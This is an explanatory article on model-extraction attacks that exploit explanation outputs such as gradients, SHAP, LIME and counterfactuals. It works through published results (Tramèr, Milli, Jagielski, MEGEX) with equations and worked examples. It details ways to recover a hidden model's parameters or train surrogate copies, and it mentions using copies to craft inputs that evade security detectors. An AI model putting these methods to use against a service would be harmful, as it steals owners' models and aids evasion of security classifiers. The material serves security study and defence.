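# Stealing machine-learning models through their explanations, and why security classifiers are little studied

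## What model extraction is and what explanations reveal

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Attackers have this opportunity because many companies sell a model's predictions while keeping the model secret. A customer sends an input over the internet and gets a prediction back, but never sees the training data or the parameters, the learned numbers inside the model. The earliest work dates from 2005, though *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) found that most of the literature has appeared since 2016. The attacks have since spread to language models and the components of self-driving cars, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

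Some services attach an explanation to each prediction, so that a borrower can see why a loan was refused or an analyst can check an alarm. The explanation also gives an attacker extra information about the model.

A small invented example will serve throughout. A lender's model looks at two features, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and computes a score:

$$s = 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt} - 3.5$$

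The logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score $s$ into a probability of approval, and the lender approves when $s$ is zero or more. Someone who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 scores −1.5, a probability of about 0.18, so the lender refuses them.

The attacker knows none of the three numbers in the formula. He makes up a few hundred applications, submits them, records the answers and trains his own classifier on this data. The lender's model is called the target model, and the attacker's is called the surrogate. The number of applications he may send is his query budget, and any real applications he already had are his auxiliary data.

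How quickly an attacker can extract the model depends on what it returns. A bare "refused" is a hard label, which shows which side of the decision boundary (here the line where $s = 0$) the application is on but not how far it is from the line. A probability is much more useful, because undoing the logistic function turns 0.18 back into a score $s$ of roughly −1.5, which gives the attacker a linear equation in three unknowns. Three suitably different applications are enough to solve for all three, and a model with $d$ features needs $d+1$.

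In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this algebra to copy logistic regressions hosted by Amazon (650 and 1,485 queries) and a search procedure to copy decision trees hosted by BigML (1,150 and 4,013 queries). The targets were stand-ins they had trained themselves, and each copy matched its target on every input they tested. When they used only the predicted labels, without probabilities, their attacks still matched targets on more than 99% of the input space but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Many models could therefore already be stolen without explanations, and any claim that explanations make models stealable has to take this into account.

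### A correct copy and a faithful copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants predictions without paying for them, so the copy only needs to give the right answers. An attacker on reconnaissance is preparing another attack, such as a malicious file that a detector will let through, and needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target.

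Each aim has its own measure. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the target assigns to input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the surrogate's, and $y$ for the true label:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat f(x) = f(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\hat f(x) = y\big]$$

In practice, researchers measure fidelity by counting how often the surrogate and the target agree on a test set drawn from the distribution $D$. Suppose the target is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. A perfect replica has 100% fidelity but 90% accuracy, because it copies the target's 100 errors. A surrogate that is right on all 1,000 has 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on those 100 applications.

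Papers don't always use these words. Oliynyk and colleagues list "agreement", "similarity" and, confusingly, "extraction accuracy" as other names for fidelity, and "victim model" and "oracle" for the target.

Fidelity can vary quite a bit with the choice of $D$. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small neural network with 1,112 queries, the surrogate agreed with it on 98.17% of ordinary test data but on 94.32% of points drawn uniformly from the input space. Rare classes are a worse problem. If an intrusion detector raises an alarm on 1% of traffic, a surrogate that never raises one has 99% fidelity and is worthless. A fidelity figure for a security classifier therefore means little without the share of alarms in the test data.

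Functional equivalence is the top of the scale, where the two models agree on every possible input. Surrogates trained on recorded answers tend to fall short of it. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which fidelity reached at most 93.4%, even though the attacker had all of the target's training data and its training settings. To get closer, an attacker usually has to calculate the parameters instead of approximating them through training. Even then, the attacker can't expect to recover a neural network's exact parameters. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in the common ReLU type of network, doubling everything flowing into a neuron and halving everything flowing out makes no difference that a query could detect.

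### What each kind of explanation returns

A gradient explanation is a list of derivatives, one for each input feature. If $S$ is the model's score for a class and $x$ is the input, the explanation is $\partial S/\partial x$. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes it as a map of the same shape as the input, so the gradient for a photograph is also a picture, usually called a saliency map. For the refused borrower the gradient is (0.1, −0.2), so another £1,000 of income raises the score by 0.1 and another £1,000 of debt lowers it by 0.2. These numbers are the model's own weights, as they are whenever the score is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes from one input to the next, and it describes the model only near the query. For an intrusion detector, the list would show how the alarm score responds to changes such as a slightly longer connection or a few more bytes sent.

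Gradient explanations have several variants. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) takes the derivative of the probability instead of the score, which in the example shrinks both numbers to about 15% of their size but doesn't change their ratio. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranks an image's pixels by the size of the derivative. Another common version multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives (3, −1) for the borrower. This hides very little of the gradient, since the attacker chose the input and can divide by it wherever it isn't zero.

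Feature-importance explanations also return one number per feature, but the numbers mean something else. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works by experiment. It makes many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

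Here $f(z)$ is the model's numerical output on an altered version $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, and $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as which words of a message remain. LIME chooses the $g$ that makes this sum small while using only a few features. The customer sees the weights of $g$, which for the borrower might be a two-line list with income counting against approval. The attacker gets a rough linear approximation of the target model that is valid near one input and omits the less important features.

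*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's output for an input and its average output among the input's features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. For a linear model with independent features, the share is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. If the lender's applicants earn £40,000 and owe £8,000 on average, the average score is −1.1. The borrower's income contributes 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1.0 and the debt contributes −0.2 × (5 − 8) = +0.6, which brings the total to −1.5. Debt has a negative weight but a positive SHAP score here because this applicant owes less than average, so an attacker who mistook SHAP scores for gradients would get the sign of the debt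 weight wrong.

Services that use SHAP will also return different scores for the same model and applicant if they differ in how they compute the output when some features are unknown. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores satisfies their conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof holds only after someone has chosen how to compute that output.

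A counterfactual explanation returns a point in the input space. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the standard example: an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan at £45,000. The invented lender produces the same statement, since an income of 45 with a debt of 5 gives a score of exactly zero. Ideally the counterfactual is the smallest change that flips the outcome:

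$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; \text{dist}(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance, and there are usually several candidates. An income of £43,000 with a debt of £4,000 would also work, but paying off the whole debt would not, because the score would still be −0.5. For an intrusion detector, the counterfactual of a blocked connection would be a similar connection that the detector lets through, which is what an intruder wants.

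Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because companies resist disclosing trade secrets, and a single statement about incomes and loans doesn't describe the inside of the model. But each statement gives an attacker a point close to the decision boundary, which someone copying a classifier is trying to find.

### Hidden parameters behind a generous interface

Security researchers usually sort attacks into white-box, where the attacker can inspect the model, and black-box, where the attacker can only query it. In *SoK*, a survey of 25 attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that "black-box" has become too coarse, because it covers a service that returns a hard label, one that adds a counterfactual, and one that returns the full gradient. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues that the survey discusses, the interface returned a gradient with every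 answer but kept the parameters hidden. The hidden parameters rule out calling this white-box, but calling it black-box puts it in the same class as a yes-or-no service, from which an attacker learns far less per query.

Oksuz and colleagues therefore describe each attack by six separate items: its goal, what the attacker knows about the model, what the predictions contain, how he gets hold of an explanation, what other data he has, and his query budget. For the fourth they found five routes:

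- *Target-released.* The service returns an explanation along with its answer to the attacker's own query. The imaginary bank in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, works like this: it voluntarily gives each loan applicant a truthful account of the decision.
- *Attacker-derived.* The attacker works out an explanation himself, from the target's predictions or from a surrogate. Switching off the explanation feature doesn't stop him.
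- *Secondary disclosure.* The service explains a decision to somebody else, and the attacker obtains that report because its owner shared it or because he intercepted or stole it.
- *Privileged access.* The attacker uses quantities that only the people training or debugging the model normally see.
- *Released global artifact.* The owner publishes a simplified model that approximates the whole target. Limits on queries are no help after that.

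All thirteen extraction studies in the survey use the first route, and one also tries the second. The other three routes appear in attacks on private data. The extraction experiments therefore almost entirely concern services that return explanations to anyone who sends a query, and they provide much less evidence about products that show explanations only to the owner's staff.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

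An attack that uses explanations and succeeds hasn't thereby shown that the explanations mattered. Oksuz and colleagues define the marginal leakage as a difference between two runs of the same attack:

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

$M$ is a measure of success such as fidelity, $A$ the attack, $o$ the prediction output, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the auxiliary knowledge and $Q$ the query budget. Only $e$ differs between the two terms. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

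For the invented lender, the same explanation of the same model can leak a lot or nothing, depending on the attacker's query budget and what the lender returns. If the lender returns probabilities, an attacker with three queries can recover the model exactly without any explanation, so the marginal leakage is zero. With only one query, the prediction alone gives one equation for three unknowns, but adding a gradient lets the attacker recover the whole model. If the lender returns only hard labels, the explanation still helps the attacker at much larger query budgets.

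If a new attack changes both how it chooses queries and what it receives in return, comparing it with an older attack doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Suppose an old attack sends random queries, sees only predictions and reaches 80% fidelity, while a new one chooses its queries more cleverly, also receives counterfactuals and reaches 92%. Separating the two effects requires a third run that uses the new attack's query method but sees only predictions. If that run reaches 89%, better querying added 9 points and the explanations added 3.

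The survey includes a real example of this from membership inference, a related field in which the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. Liu and colleagues combined explanations with a new procedure that sends several queries per record. In their control experiment, the procedure without explanations also did substantially better than older attacks.

The formula doesn't settle cases where the attacker uses the explanation to choose the next query, because removing the explanation also changes the query strategy. The fairest comparison is then probably with the best prediction-only strategy available at the same budget, so the measured leakage will depend on how hard the researchers looked for that strategy.

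The query budget is also an ambiguous measure. A counterfactual gives the attacker a second labelled point from one request, so some of its benefit may come from the extra data. With LIME, a single request can trigger thousands of evaluations inside the service; Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one of their timing examples. Oksuz and colleagues want papers to state whether their queries are requests or evaluations, because "100 queries" can describe very different amounts of information.

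## Recovering parameters from gradient explanations

As the lender example showed, one query with a gradient is enough to recover a linear model. Suppose the hidden model is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$$

and the attacker queries it at (1, 1). The service returns the value 1.5 and the gradient (2, −1). The gradient is simply the two weights. Together they account for 2 − 1 = 1 of the 1.5, so the intercept must be 0.5. (Counterfactuals can also reveal this model exactly, by a route that a later section describes.)

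If the service returns a probability instead, the logistic function (also called the sigmoid) shrinks the gradient. At (1, 1) the probability is $p = 0.818$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(2, -1) = 0.149 \times (2, -1) = (0.298, -0.149)$$

The service also returned $p$, so the attacker can compute the factor 0.149 and divide by it to get (2, −1) again. Undoing the sigmoid turns 0.818 back into the score of 1.5, and the intercept follows as before. If the service returned only a hard label with the gradient, one query would reveal the ratio of the weights but not their size. Recovery can also fail when the prediction is very confident. At a score of 7, the probability is 0.9991, which a service that rounds to two decimals returns as 1.00, so the attacker computes $p(1-p)$ as zero. He can avoid this by querying closer to the decision boundary.

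Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, used the same rescaling for a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images, where one query that returns a gradient replaces 784 that return predictions. Most of their paper is about whether an attacker can also use gradients to reconstruct neural networks, which have no single set of weights to read off.

### A network with one hidden layer

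Their theorem covers networks of this form:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

The network has $d$ input features and $h$ hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $A_i \cdot x$, and applies the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero is off. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. This is called a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights.

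A made-up network with two features and two units shows how the attack works:

$$f(x) = \max(3x_1 + 4x_2,\, 0) - 2\max(x_1,\, 0)$$

The attacker only needs the products $w_i A_i$, here (3, 4) and (−2, 0), because no query can reveal how the scale is split between $w_i$ and $A_i$.

The gradient at any input is the sum of the products for the units that are on. It stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps by exactly that unit's product. Suppose the attacker moves along the line of points $(t,\, 1-t)$:

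| Position on the line | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $t < 0$ | first | (3, 4) |
| $0 < t < 4$ | both | (1, 4) |
| $t > 4$ | second | (−2, 0) |

At $t = 0$ the gradient changes by (1, 4) − (3, 4) = (−2, 0), the second unit's product. At $t = 4$ it changes by (−2, 0) − (1, 4) = (−3, −4), the negative of the first unit's product, because that unit switches off there.

The attacker finds the jumps by binary search. He might start with the stretch from $t = -5$ to $t = 7$ and ask for the gradient at both ends and at the midpoint, $t = 1$. The left end and the midpoint have different gradients, so a jump lies between them. The next midpoint, $t = -2$, has the same gradient as the left end, so the jump lies between −2 and 1. Once the interval is very short, he records the difference between the gradients at its two ends. He then searches the rest of the line for the next jump.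 Milli and colleagues choose the line at random, so that it almost certainly crosses every unit's switching point once and the crossings are probably far enough apart to separate.

Jagielski and colleagues later found a faster search. If there is only one jump between two points, the function consists of two straight pieces, and the attacker can calculate where they meet from the values and slopes at the ends. In the example, the pieces on either side of the first jump are $4 - t$ and $4 - 3t$, which meet at $t = 0$. The attacker can then check whether there was only one jump with one more query at that point.

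### Why the units must be independent

Binary search works only if two points with the same gradient have no jump between them. Milli and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the rows $A_1, \dots, A_h$ to be linearly independent, meaning that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Two different sets of active units then can't add up to the same gradient.

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example of what goes wrong otherwise:

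$$F(x) = \max(x-a,\,0) + \max(x-a-\delta,\,0) - \max(2x-2a-\delta,\,0)$$

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump of width $\delta$. The gradient is zero at both ends of the line and almost certainly at the midpoint too, so the attacker can't tell which half to search. He has to try points until one lands on the bump, which takes on the order of $1/\delta$ queries.

Independence also means that there can't be more hidden units than input features. Images with 784 pixels allow up to 784 hidden units, but a detector with 40 features and 100 hidden units would fall outside the theorem. Milli and colleagues further assume that each row has length one and that no two rows point the same way. These assumptions don't make the theorem less general, because the attacker can always rescale a unit or merge two that point the same way.

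### Recovering the signs

The jump of (−3, −4) at $t = 4$ means that either a unit $\max(3x_1+4x_2, 0)$ switched off or a unit $\max(-3x_1-4x_2, 0)$ switched on. The two candidates differ only by a linear function, since $\max(z,0) - \max(-z,0) = z$. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so searching for jumps cannot tell them apart.

Milli and colleagues resolve this with function values. They write the network as a sum of both versions of every unit, each with an unknown coefficient, which gives $2h$ unknowns. They then query $h$ points from a single region, together with the same points multiplied by −1. In the example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) return the values 1 and 5. If $a$ is the coefficient of $\max(2x_1, 0)$ and $b$ that of $\max(3x_1 + 4x_2, 0)$, then

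$$2a + 3b = 1, \qquad 2a + 7b = 5$$

so $b = 1$ and $a = -1$. The opposite points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) both return 0, which rules out the two reversed versions. The attacker now has the whole function, and his surrogate agrees with the target on every possible input.

This step also assumes that the rows are independent and that the units have no biases (constants added to the weighted sum). If the rows were dependent, the equations would have no unique solution. The opposite points are useful because every unit that is on at $x$ is off at $-x$, but this is true only without biases, which practical networks nearly always have.

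### How many queries this takes

According to the theorem, the attack succeeds with high probability after $O(h \log h)$ queries, each returning a value and a gradient. If the search fails, the algorithm reports the failure. The bound doesn't depend on the number of input features, $d$, because each gradient contains $d$ numbers.

An attacker without gradients needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, written $\Omega(dh)$, because the network has about $dh$ weights and each prediction supplies one number. Milli and colleagues call these "membership queries" and some later papers call them "label queries", but each query returns the numerical output $f(x)$, which gives much more information than a hard label.

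When $d = 784$ and $h = 100$, the hidden layer has 78,400 weights, so the attacker needs at least roughly 78,400 predictions. By the same count, 100 gradients could be enough, since each contains 784 numbers. The actual algorithm needs more. With the settings in the paper's proof and a 10% risk of failure, each search takes around 40 halvings, which brings the total to about 4,000 gradient queries, still only about a twentieth of the minimum number of predictions.

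Comparing an actual attack with a theoretical minimum somewhat understates the advantage of gradients, though. Milli and colleagues also describe a version of their algorithm that uses only predictions and estimates each gradient by changing one feature at a time. It needs $d$ extra predictions per gradient, so 4,000 gradient queries become about 3 million predictions. For the same method, gradient explanations therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of about $d$.

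An attacker can recover some models' parameters from predictions alone, without gradient explanations. Jagielski and colleagues, who note that nobody had implemented the gradient algorithm, built a prediction-only attack on the same idea and ran it on image classifiers with one hidden layer. They used about 150,000 queries for a network with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000, or roughly twelve per parameter. Fidelity on the MNIST test set was 100% for the smaller network and 99.98% for the larger. The attack needed raw scores to 64-bit precision, which few services would return. Gradients would reveal almost nothing more to an attacker who had those scores and a million queries, but they could reveal the entire model to one with only a few thousand queries.

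### Training a surrogate to match gradients

For their experiments, Milli and colleagues switched to a simpler method that works on any network the attacker can differentiate. The attacker trains a surrogate $\hat f$ in the usual way but penalises it for having the wrong gradients as well as the wrong predictions:

$$\ell(x) = \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\, \ell_M(x)$$

Here $\ell_M$ is the ordinary loss on predictions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The control runs used $\ell_M$ alone, so comparing against them gives a fairly clean measurement of how much information the explanations leak beyond the predictions.

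The experiments used three targets trained on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and three trained on CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker drew queries from 10,000 images that the target hadn't been trained on, and in the main experiments the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
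|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | 784 in theory, about 1,000 in the experiment |
| MNIST, convolutional, 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 100 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR10, VGG11 and ResNet-18, 75% accuracy | about a tenth as many | baseline |

Gradients helped least with VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are much larger image networks than the others. The reduction seems to depend more on the model's complexity than on the task's difficulty, since it was a hundredfold for the convolutional network on both datasets.

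Gradient explanations reduce the number of queries needed partly because each one returns more numbers than a prediction does. An MNIST gradient contains 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain 7,840, assuming the service explains one class per query. A thousand predictions, each with ten class probabilities, contain 10,000. For the convolutional network on CIFAR10, 100 gradients contain about 307,000 numbers, while the 10,000 predictions contain 100,000. Per number returned, gradients were only slightly better on MNIST and were worse on CIFAR10. Limiting requests still protects a service less if it returns gradients, because each request reveals far more.

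The attacker doesn't always know the target's architecture. When Milli and colleagues copied a one-layer network with a two-layer surrogate, gradients still cut the number of queries by a factor of 100. When they copied a two-layer network with a one-layer surrogate, gradients initially cut it only by a factor of 10. Gradients also cut queries tenfold for VGG11 surrogates of ResNet-18, but they hardly helped ResNet-18 surrogates of VGG11, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

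Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise. On the MNIST convolutional network, ten gradient queries gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries gave 71%. On CIFAR10, the corresponding figures were 50% and 11%, where guessing would give 10%. Later work on data-free extraction, covered in the next section, builds on this advantage.

All these results are accuracies, which don't show whether the surrogate copies the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity in a preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and found that gradient matching raised it from 95% to 96.5%. That removes nearly a third of the disagreements, but is much less dramatic than a hundredfold reduction in queries.

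### Smoothed and rounded gradients

Services often process gradients before showing them. SmoothGrad, a common method, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting gradients, which makes the saliency map look cleaner. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw and smoothed gradients in their training experiments. They expected enough noise to degrade the surrogate, but on MNIST they did not reach that point even with noise at 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images.

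*Local Additive Feature Attribution* helps explain this. The SmoothGrad average is, in expectation, the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so the attacker still trains on correct derivatives of a closely related function. This does not hold if the service takes absolute values before averaging, as some versions of SmoothGrad do.

The exact algorithm is more fragile. Smoothing spreads each jump over a range of inputs, so subtracting two nearby gradients no longer isolates a single unit. Rounding hides any jump smaller than the rounding step and adds error to the rest. Milli and colleagues didn't test rounded gradients, and the closest evidence concerns predictions. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimals weakened their equation-solving attack, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only hard labels. Jagielski and colleagues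 say that perturbing the returned probabilities breaks their own exact attack. Rounding gradients would probably stop exact recovery of a network too, but I expect it to give much less protection against a surrogate trained to match the gradients, and almost none for a linear model.

### Later theory

Theorists have since removed most of the restrictions for networks with one hidden layer, using only predictions. Their results also apply to services that return gradients, since an attacker who receives gradients also sees predictions.

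Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption and allow biases. They cut the line into equal intervals rather than using a binary search, compare the gradients of neighbouring and distant intervals, and use regression to combine the units they find. The surrogate is approximate, with a small average error on normally distributed inputs, but the number of queries is polynomial for every such network.

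Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recover the function exactly for any number of hidden units, provided that the weights avoid certain rare coincidences. They also avoid the sign problem by accepting either version of a unit and adding one linear term to the surrogate to correct the total, which works because the two versions differ by a linear function. Their method extends to two hidden layers if the first is no wider than the input and the second meets a condition on its derivatives. This partly answers whether Milli and colleagues' result extends to one more layer, which they had left open.

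Jagielski and colleagues give several reasons why deeper networks are harder. The attacker finds jumps from every layer mixed together and must work out which layer each belongs to. He can't directly control the inputs of a unit in a later layer, because they are the outputs of earlier units. Small errors in the first layer also grow through the later layers. Exact gradients would remove the errors from estimating derivatives, but the first two problems would remain.

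Most progress on extracting deeper networks has come from researchers who treat extraction as codebreaking. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models (2020)* argued that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries, so it would be surprising if neural networks withstood them without being designed to. Early attacks recovered the signs of a layer's units by trying combinations, and there are $2^{100}$ combinations for a layer of 100 units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models (2023)* replaced this with methods that run in time polynomial in the number of units, and demonstrated sign recovery on a CIFAR10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units. Weight recovery still tended to fail after the first few layers. *Navigating the Deep (2025)* traced this partly to systems of equations with too little information to determine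 the weights, and presented the first complete extraction in polynomial time.

Even hard labels can be enough to extract small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery (2026)* describes complete attacks on trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The surrogates agreed with their targets on over 98% of normally distributed random inputs, though collecting the necessary boundary points took many queries.

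No method will work efficiently on every network. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker can only search blindly for that fraction. Gradients wouldn't help, because they are zero on the same inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves further lower bounds for learning ReLU networks of constant depth from queries. These networks are worst cases, and the successful attacks on trained networks suggest that ordinary training rarely produces them.

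Milli and colleagues also asked whether about $kh$ gradient queries could recover a network with $k$ layers of $h$ units. The later attacks use queries that return predictions or hard labels, so their results don't show how many fewer queries an attacker would need to recover a deep network from gradient explanations.

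## Training copies of deep networks on gradients and saliency maps

Attackers usually copy deep networks by training a surrogate, which requires inputs to send to the target. Experiments by Milli and colleagues showed that random noise works poorly when the attacker sees only predictions. Data-free extraction instead uses images from a generator, a second network that the attacker trains to produce useful queries. The attacker needs to know little more than the input format, such as the image size in pixels.

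The most useful queries are those on which surrogate and target disagree, since the surrogate still has something to learn there. The attacker therefore trains the generator $G$ to increase the disagreement and the surrogate $\hat f$ to reduce it:

$$\min_{\hat f}\,\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\ell\big(\hat f(G(z)),\, f(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it, and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two models' predictions are.

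To train the generator, the attacker must know which changes to an image would increase the disagreement between the surrogate and the target. Take the target $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ from the previous section and a poor early surrogate, $\hat f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. At (1, 1) the target returns 1.5 and the surrogate returns 2, a difference of 0.5. The gradient of this difference is (1, 1) − (2, −1) = (−1, 2). After a small step in that direction, to (0.9, 1.2), they return 1.1 and 2.1, and the difference doubles to 1. The attacker can compute (1, 1) directly because he owns the surrogate, but he can't do the same for (2, −1), which is the target's gradient.

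An attacker who sees only predictions has to estimate the gradient. Changing one feature at a time would take 3,072 extra queries for every CIFAR-10 image. Testing a few random directions takes far fewer queries but gives a noisy estimate.

### Reading the gradient from the explanation

Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, take the gradient from the explanation instead. Their attack alternates between two steps until the query budget runs out:

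1. *Train the generator.* The attacker generates images, sends them to the target, and receives predictions and gradient explanations. He works out how the disagreement changes with each pixel and adjusts the generator to increase it.
2. *Train the surrogate.* He generates new images, asks only for predictions, and adjusts the surrogate to match them.

The first step uses the chain rule. If $L(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, then

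$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f}\,\nabla_x \hat f(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The target's gradient, $\nabla_x f(x)$, is the only term the attacker can't compute from the predictions and his own surrogate. Once the service supplies it, he can train the generator exactly as if he had the target's parameters. He uses the explanations only to choose better queries, and never trains the surrogate on them.

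The formula needs the gradient of every class probability, so for ten classes each explanation contains 30,720 numbers. A service that explains only the predicted class would return a tenth of that, and the attacker would have to find the rest some other way.

The usual summary of the results comes from a 2024 version of the paper. As Oksuz and colleagues report it, a prediction-only attack reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, while MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million and 91.61% after 20 million. The original 2021 paper doesn't include the 2.5 million figure. It compares the attacks at 20 million queries and gives 92.3% for MEGEX and 80.6% for the prediction-only attack.

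That baseline is a rerun of DFME, a data-free attack by Truong and colleagues, whose own paper reports 88.1%. If 88.1% is right, MEGEX's advantage at 20 million queries shrinks from 11.7 points to 4.2. The eightfold reduction in queries would probably shrink too, because an attack that ends at 88.1% is likely to pass 81.13% well before its last query.

Even 2.5 million queries is a lot for a task this small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, so the attacker sends fifty queries for every training image. At ten requests a second, 2.5 million queries would take about three days, compared with 23 days for 20 million. At an assumed price of $1 per thousand requests, they would cost $2,500 instead of $20,000. A determined competitor could afford either, but a limit of a few thousand requests a day per customer would make both impractical from a single account. An attacker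 who can collect realistic images has little reason to use this method.

### Why processed gradients are less useful

Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested how two common kinds of processing affect the attack in a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*. They built on DFME's published code and changed where the gradient came from, so the comparison comes close to isolating marginal leakage. They also ran two useful controls. In one, the attacker had free access to the target's gradients. In the other, the generator was never trained, so the surrogate learned from arbitrary images.

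SmoothGrad explanations worked badly for the attacker on CIFAR-10. After 20 million queries, the surrogate had about 60% accuracy when the service averaged the gradients over 25 noisy copies of each image, and about 40% when it used one or ten copies. DFME had reached about 80% with the same number of queries in the 2021 paper, so an attacker would have done better to ignore the SmoothGrad explanations. Raw gradients, however, worked as well as free access to the target.

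Smoothing had made almost no difference to the attack by Milli and colleagues, but their queries came from a fixed set of images. In MEGEX the gradient determines how the generator changes, so an error in the gradient also affects every later query. With a single noisy copy, SmoothGrad returns the correct gradient for a slightly different image, and averaging more copies reduces the effect of that shift.

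On the other two datasets, the controls give little evidence that the explanations helped. Fashion-MNIST surrogates reached about the same accuracy and fidelity whether the attacker used raw gradients, SmoothGrad or predictions alone. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, every attack did about equally well, including the one with the untrained generator. In the 2024 version, Oksuz and colleagues write that processed gradients were useful on these two datasets, but in the 2022 experiments attacks could succeed there with or without them.

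Miura and colleagues conclude that harder datasets require more accurate gradients. This fits the controls, in which SVHN didn't need a trained generator, Fashion-MNIST needed one but rough gradients were enough, and CIFAR-10 needed accurate gradients.

The second kind of processing, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the input, then multiplies the result by the input. Miura and colleagues tried to undo this with two explanations per image, one for $x$ and one for a very slightly brighter copy:

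$$\frac{IG\big((1+\alpha)x\big) - IG(x)}{\alpha} \approx \nabla_x f(x)$$

The attack reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10 and also failed on Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that the recovered gradients were inaccurate, because the method assumes the network behaves linearly between the two inputs. In earlier work, they had recovered gradients this way from networks with up to four layers but had struggled with deeper ones such as ResNet-18.

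The formula may partly explain the 2022 failure. For the one-feature model $f(x) = ax$, Integrated Gradients returns $ax$, and the formula gives $ax$ again instead of the gradient $a$. The attacker still has to divide by the input, but neither the formula nor the pseudocode includes this step. If the code omitted it too, the generator was training on the wrong gradients. The 2024 version apparently had more success with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, so the 2022 failure is weak evidence that this kind of explanation is safe to release.

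### Saliency maps as a second training target

The attacker can also train the surrogate to reproduce the explanations. Zhao and colleagues describe the general aim as matching the target's predictions and its explanations together, which gives a joint loss of this form:

$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\text{pred}}\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{exp}}\big(\hat e(x), e(x)\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the target's explanation, $\hat e(x)$ is the surrogate's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. The gradient matching in the previous section is the case where both explanations are raw gradients.

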